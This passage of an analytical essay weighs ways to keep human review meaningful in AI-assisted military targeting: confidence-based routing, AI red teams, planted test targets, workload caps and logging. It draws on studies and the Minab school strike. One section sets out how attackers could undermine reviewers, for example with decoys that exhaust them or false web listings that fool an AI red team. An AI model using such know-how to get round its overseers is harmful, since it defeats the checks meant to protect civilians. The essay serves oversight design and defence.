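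Michael Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, thinks armies apply human judgment at the wrong stage. In an essay for the Modern War Institute, he proposes that people decide at the design stage how many missed threats to accept in order to spare civilians. Operators would then stop serving as the last-minute check on each target and watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as odd outputs or strikes that depart from the expected pattern.

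Santoro illustrates the argument with a white van. Intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers see one that may be harmless or carrying explosives. They judge it by its movements, the time of day and how close it is to known threats. If those cues are regular enough to guide a tired soldier, he argues, engineers can build them into a model. Critics reply that combat is too varied for any training set, and he asks why one operator under extreme time pressure would handle new situations better than the model.

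Santoro has some support on snap judgments. In a 2021 study by Liu and colleagues, people working with an AI on unfamiliar cases did no better than the AI alone. But a soldier can also wait, radio a colleague or ask for a drone to take another look. Santoro's argument is about an operator who has "no more information than the system itself possesses", and reviewers of fixed targets can often get more. At Minab, a web search or a recent satellite picture would have given a reviewer more information than the target file did.

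The people monitoring the system also need to know which of its targets were wrong. Suppose a force strikes 300 targets a day and the model's precision falls from 95 to 90 percent. Without checks on individual targets, that adds 15 wrong strikes a day. If analysts recheck a random hundred nominations a week and take three weeks to notice the fall, the force will have made 315 extra wrong strikes. Checks on individual targets would stop some of these strikes and reveal the problem sooner.

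Gaube and colleagues connect the two kinds of oversight. In their medical example, a radiologist corrects single reports and flags a pattern of errors, and a developer uses the flags to retrain the software. They also note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. Santoro gives operators that job, though he would provide technology to help them.

If a system chose a school as a target, Santoro would assign responsibility using the distinctions military justice already makes between mistakes, negligence and deliberate wrongdoing, extended to engineers and procurement officers. An engineer who ignored a known fault would bear more responsibility than one who followed the rules in good faith. This is a sensible principle, but it doesn't remove the legal duty to verify each target, and good average performance doesn't satisfy that duty.

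### Letting the software decide what people check

Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff (2022), in *Expediting the targeting process responsibly using artificial intelligence*, designed a controller that decides which targeting steps need a person. At each stage, it uses the model's confidence and the commander's current tolerance for risk to decide whether the software can proceed alone or needs explicit human verification. Only people may verify and authorise the fire mission at the end.

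The controller uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "confidence is high" can be partly true, on a scale from 0 to 1. In an invented example, the controller skips the human check if "confidence is high" and "the commander accepts risk" both have values of at least 0.5. For the farm shed, which scored 0.93, "confidence is high" might have a value of 0.9. A cautious commander sets the risk value at 0.3, so an analyst checks the shed. After a rocket hits the port, the commander raises the risk value to 0.8, and the software skips the analyst even though there is no new information about the shed.

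Sending reviewers only the most doubtful nominations lets them spend their time where it helps most. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong and reviewers have 100 hours. If they spend six minutes on every nomination and catch 30 percent of the errors, 70 get through. If the controller sends them only the 400 most doubtful nominations, they have 15 minutes for each. If those 400 contain 60 of the errors and the reviewers catch 60 percent of them, they catch 36, and 64 of the original 100 get through.

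That small gain depends on the confidence scores. If the scores were unrelated to which nominations were wrong, the 400 would contain only 40 errors. The reviewers would catch 24 of those, and 76 errors in all would get through, which is worse than checking every nomination briefly.

Confident errors are the bigger problem, because the controller exempts them from review. Confidence in the label on the Minab school stayed high throughout, so such a controller might well have passed it along until the final approval. Having people review a random sample of the high-confidence nominations would at least show how often such errors get through. The commander's risk tolerance also needs a clearer definition, because missing a launcher endangers the commander's own side, while hitting the wrong shed endangers the people sleeping in it.

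In their summary of the design, Lowrance and colleagues do not claim a measured reduction in errors. Concentrating on doubtful cases would probably suit the reviewers, since the people who checked exam marks for Faas and colleagues preferred to work that way.

### A second AI that argues against the target

An article in War on the Rocks proposes using AI as a "live red team", an adversary on one's own side that looks for faults in a plan. It would test each recommendation against legal, ethical and strategic criteria while the staff were still working on the target. It could also find relevant precedents or warn that an ally would object. The writer expects commanders to want this because a wrong strike could end their careers and possibly send them to prison.

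Different models make different mistakes. In the Vals AI test, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 usually marked the Minab school as a target and OpenAI's models never did, so a headquarters that ran both would usually have had a disagreement to investigate.

The benefit shrinks when both systems rely on the same evidence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and the second model catches 60 percent of the errors for which it has independent evidence. With independent evidence for all 100, it catches 60. If 70 of the errors come from old database entries that both models treat as true, it can catch errors only among the other 30, and it catches 18. A red team that could search the web and recent imagery would have had a good chance of finding the Minab school, while one that read only the target file would have had little reason to object.

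Language models can also produce an argument against almost anything. If a model raises three objections to each of 1,500 nominations, reading them at one a minute takes 75 hours. Engineers can make the model object less often, but reviewers may then take the absence of an objection as clearance, much as some of Central Command's staff assumed that Maven checked for stale data. A narrow question with a checkable answer, such as whether there is a school, clinic or shelter within 200 metres, avoids much of both problems.

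The War on the Rocks article acknowledges that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved, and treats this as a problem for designers to solve. Palantir's new checks are the closest thing to a trial of redesigned review, but no error rates for them are public.

### Judging before seeing the answer

Reviewers could look at the evidence and write down what they think is there before they see the model's box, label or score. This would reduce anchoring.

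Civilian experiments support this proposal more strongly than most of the others. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared ordinary explanations of an AI's advice with designs that made people think for themselves, for example by asking for their own answer first. These designs reduced over-reliance on wrong advice, but people liked them less. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists. Those who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, and they took no longer over the task.

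However, the radiologists became less likely to agree with the AI both when it was right and when it was wrong. In targeting, that would mean rejecting more real launchers as well as more lorries mistaken for launchers. The radiologists were also less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI, so people can become attached to their own first judgment too. Many participants in the drone and aircraft experiments deferred to bad advice even though they had answered first, so having reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer is at best a partial remedy.

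Having analysts judge the evidence before they see the model's output suits some targets better than others. An analyst can describe a shed from an unmarked picture, but nobody can form a first impression of whether a man belongs to an armed group by reading a million phone records. Even with pictures, an analyst who receives only flagged ones knows that the model detected something in each. Mixing in unflagged pictures would hide this, but analysts would have more pictures to review.

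The method might have helped at Minab. An analyst who received the December 2025 image without the military label would have had a fair chance of identifying a school.

### Planting false targets

At many airports, software occasionally inserts the image of a gun or a bomb into the X-ray of an ordinary bag. The screener should flag it, and the software then reveals that the item was a test and records the result. This method, called threat image projection, lets supervisors measure how often screeners catch these items and gives screeners regular practice at finding rare things.

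People searching for something are much more likely to miss it when it is rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2005 that volunteers searching cluttered pictures for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only 1 percent did.

In targeting, testers would mix nominations they know to be false in with the real ones. If 20 reviewers each saw two of these a day, the headquarters would have 100 results in under three days. If the reviewers caught 60 of the 100, the true detection rate would probably be between 50 and 70 percent. That estimate is imprecise, but it is better than having no public figures, as is the case now.

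Planted errors could also make it reasonable for reviewers to stay suspicious. If a good model makes only 10 errors in 1,000 nominations, and a warning sign appears in 60 percent of wrong nominations and 5 percent of right ones, the sign is usually a false alarm and reviewers learn to ignore it. If testers add 90 false nominations, the sign appears about 110 times and 60 of those nominations are wrong, so reviewers who act on it are right more often than not.

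They would still reject about 50 real targets to catch 6 real errors. A commander may find that acceptable when the targets are people's homes but not when they are launchers about to fire. In this case, the tests also take up about a twelfth of the reviewers' work.

The gravest danger is that someone bombs a planted target. Airport software only has to prevent a passenger from missing a flight, but a headquarters would need a safeguard that keeps test coordinates from ever reaching an aircraft, and would have to test that safeguard. Planted targets must also resemble real mistakes. If they are all lorries with odd shadows, reviewers will get good at spotting lorries, and their scores won't show whether they would notice a ten-year-old label on a building. Testers could check for that by planting files whose labels conflict with newer pictures.

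### Capping nominations per reviewer

A rule could limit how many nominations one person may review in a shift and let any nomination lapse if nobody has had time to check it. With the limit alone, nominations beyond it might go ahead unreviewed.

American law already caps the workload in a similar kind of review, the screening of cervical smears for cancer. After newspapers reported that overworked laboratory staff were missing cancers, Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988. Under the resulting rules, a technician may examine at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over no fewer than eight hours, and laboratories must recheck at least a tenth of the smears that technicians judge normal. Software later began to pick out the parts of a slide that look suspicious. Regulators count a slide as half when the technician looks only at those parts, so a technician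 can cover twice as many. Armed forces that adopted a cap would face the same pressure to relax it as the software improved.

A cap would sharply limit how many targets a headquarters could approve. An approving officer who spends half an hour on each nomination can consider 20 in a ten-hour shift. If officers reject one nomination in three, striking 1,000 targets requires considering 1,500 nominations, which would take 75 officers one shift. A headquarters with four officers could consider 80 in a shift.

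Commanders could get around the cap by giving approval powers to junior staff or by combining ten buildings in one nomination. The software's ranking would also have more influence, because it would determine which 80 nominations anyone saw. A cap could also be dangerous during an attack, when a launcher is about to fire and the officer on duty has already reached the limit of 20. An exception for immediate threats would solve that problem, if someone later checked how often officers used it.

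Nobody appears to have tested a particular number for targeting, and the exam-marking workshops did not vary the load to find a safe limit.

### Logging decisions

A useful log would cover every nominated target, including those rejected. It would record the model's version and threshold, the date of each piece of evidence, what appeared on the screen, who approved or rejected the target and why, and how long they took.

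The article in War on the Rocks gives the example of the 2021 Kabul strike, where investigators learned by reconstructing what analysts saw and assumed. If software nominates a target in a way nobody can trace, investigators can't reconstruct the most important step.

In September 2026, senior Democratic senators Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general unrestricted access to material on Minab and the aborted boarding of the Chinese ship. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* quotes their worry that agencies had put speed of adoption ahead of "effective governance". Inspectors can examine only the records that exist, so this access would be of limited use if the systems weren't designed to keep the right ones.

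Logs can mislead as well. A record that an officer had a file open for ten minutes doesn't show that the officer read it. If only rejections need a written reason, reviewers have another incentive to approve, so approvals should need one too. Logging only the reviewer's click would also make it easier to blame the reviewer for other people's choices. Adding the threshold, the day's expected number of strikes and the alerts that no one acted on would show what others had decided.

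### Training specialists and protecting refusals

Knowledge of AI seemed to help people in the aircraft survey, but reviewers also need to be good at the underlying work. Gaube and colleagues call it a central dilemma that using AI can weaken the expertise needed to oversee it.

In a 2025 study, Budzyń and colleagues compared bowel examinations that doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI, before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one growth that could turn cancerous in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations and 22.4 percent of the later ones. The study was observational, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall, but the doctors were experienced specialists, and the drop came within months.

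Targeting staff could keep their skills by regularly working without the software. This would also show whether a headquarters could function without its model. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would at least require the Pentagon to assess the effect of AI "on the maintenance and retention of essential warfighter skills", according to the Arms Control Association. The provision came from Senators Mark Kelly, a Democrat, and Tom Cotton, a Republican.

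Reviewers' skill helps little if objecting to a target ends their careers. American aviation has handled a similar problem since 1976 by letting crews report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does, generally waives penalties for people who promptly report their own unintentional violations. A similar system for targeting would let analysts send nominations they doubt to someone outside the chain of command, and would keep refusals out of performance reviews.

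The Defense Intelligence Agency's recent experience suggests the opposite. Whatever the reason for its director's dismissal, analysts will have noticed that it came after the agency contradicted the president.

Commanders can object that an army depends on people carrying out decisions, and that protecting reviewers would also protect one who rejects everything to stay safe. Planted targets and logs would help a headquarters see whether a reviewer's rejections were mostly right. No public study has measured whether protected reviewers catch more errors.

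### Attacks on the reviewers

Each added check also gives an enemy something else to attack. In *Secure Human Oversight of AI*, Ditz, Lazar and colleagues (2025) treat oversight as an IT system and examine how an attacker could undermine each of the four conditions for effective oversight. Attackers might impersonate reviewers, mislead them about what the system is doing, cut them off from it, or bribe or threaten them. The researchers are thinking of settings such as medicine and public administration, but a wartime enemy has a stronger motive to attack than a criminal seeking a ransom.

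Each proposal creates a different weakness that an enemy could exploit. An enemy who obtained the logs could learn which objects a detector misses, so the force must guard them as closely as the model. A cap lets an enemy use up reviewers' time with decoys. A red team that searches the internet could be deceived by a false listing that describes a barracks as a clinic, so reviewers would have to confirm such claims from other sources. These risks don't justify dropping the checks, but they make them harder to run. Ordinary defences also apply, such as monitoring networks for intruders, separating access rights and training staff to recognise manipulation.

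### Speed, redesign or fewer strikes

These proposals are part of a wider argument about how fast a force should choose its targets. Pentagon officials emphasise speed. In written testimony to the House Armed Services Committee in May, Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief, said that Maven had cut the time to synchronise targeting in Central Command's area from weeks to hours. He also described tools that "amplify human judgment", so he was not openly arguing for less checking.

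Emil Michael, the technology chief, went further that month when a senator asked him whether the rules on autonomous weapons could keep up with a programme whose budget request had risen from $225 million to $55 billion. The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War* quotes him as saying that the directive "absolutely needs updating", partly because of lessons from Iran. One of his examples was an interceptor that has to hit a hypersonic missile within 90 seconds of launch.

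That example is convincing for missiles in flight, where the object is plainly a weapon, delay gets people killed, and a person can't usefully review each interception. It does not apply to a building that has stood for a decade. Less checking per target might still be defensible if the checks caught almost nothing, which is close to what Santoro believes about rushed approvals. But the weakness of rushed approvals can also be a reason to allow more time for them.

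Others think checking can keep pace if armed forces redesign it. The writer in War on the Rocks argues that no military can keep its current form of oversight and also get the full advantage of AI, and wants allied governments to agree now on which judgments must stay human. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, expects rules to spread to planning software. Discussing legislation before Congress, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that "you now need to have some kind of governance around those too". Redesign is most likely to work where reviewers have reasonable time but use it badly. It offers little to someone with 20 seconds for each name, because planted targets, second opinions and first judgments all take time.

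Critics doubt that a better approval step is enough. On 16 September 2026 the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, heard from five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reported their warning that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over decisions made with AI. The hearing notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, 2026), also refers to the possible "erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The record included the +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender and a New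 York Times report on a drone attack in Ukraine. The commission can publicise such concerns but cannot write laws.

Human Rights Watch had made a related point to diplomats in June. Its *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes armed forces rapidly bringing AI into decisions about whom to target, what force to use and how to weigh harm to civilians.

If reviewers can't keep up, the remaining option is to limit the pace of strikes. One reason to do so is that more strikes produce more errors even if reviewers are no more rushed. If 5 percent of approved targets are wrong, 300 strikes a day hit 15 wrong targets and 1,000 hit 50. But a slower force leaves enemy launchers in action for longer and may prolong the war, and the enemy need not slow down too. These disadvantages are greatest when the targets are mobile launchers and smallest when they are buildings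 that have been on the attacker's list for years.

An experiment could narrow the disagreement. A headquarters could give trained staff its best redesigned review process, plant errors among the nominations, and run the exercise at 20, 80 and 300 nominations per officer per day. If the share of errors caught stayed about the same at 300, the supporters of redesign would have a strong case. If it fell sharply above 80, a commander who wanted more strikes would have to find more officers or accept more wrong targets.
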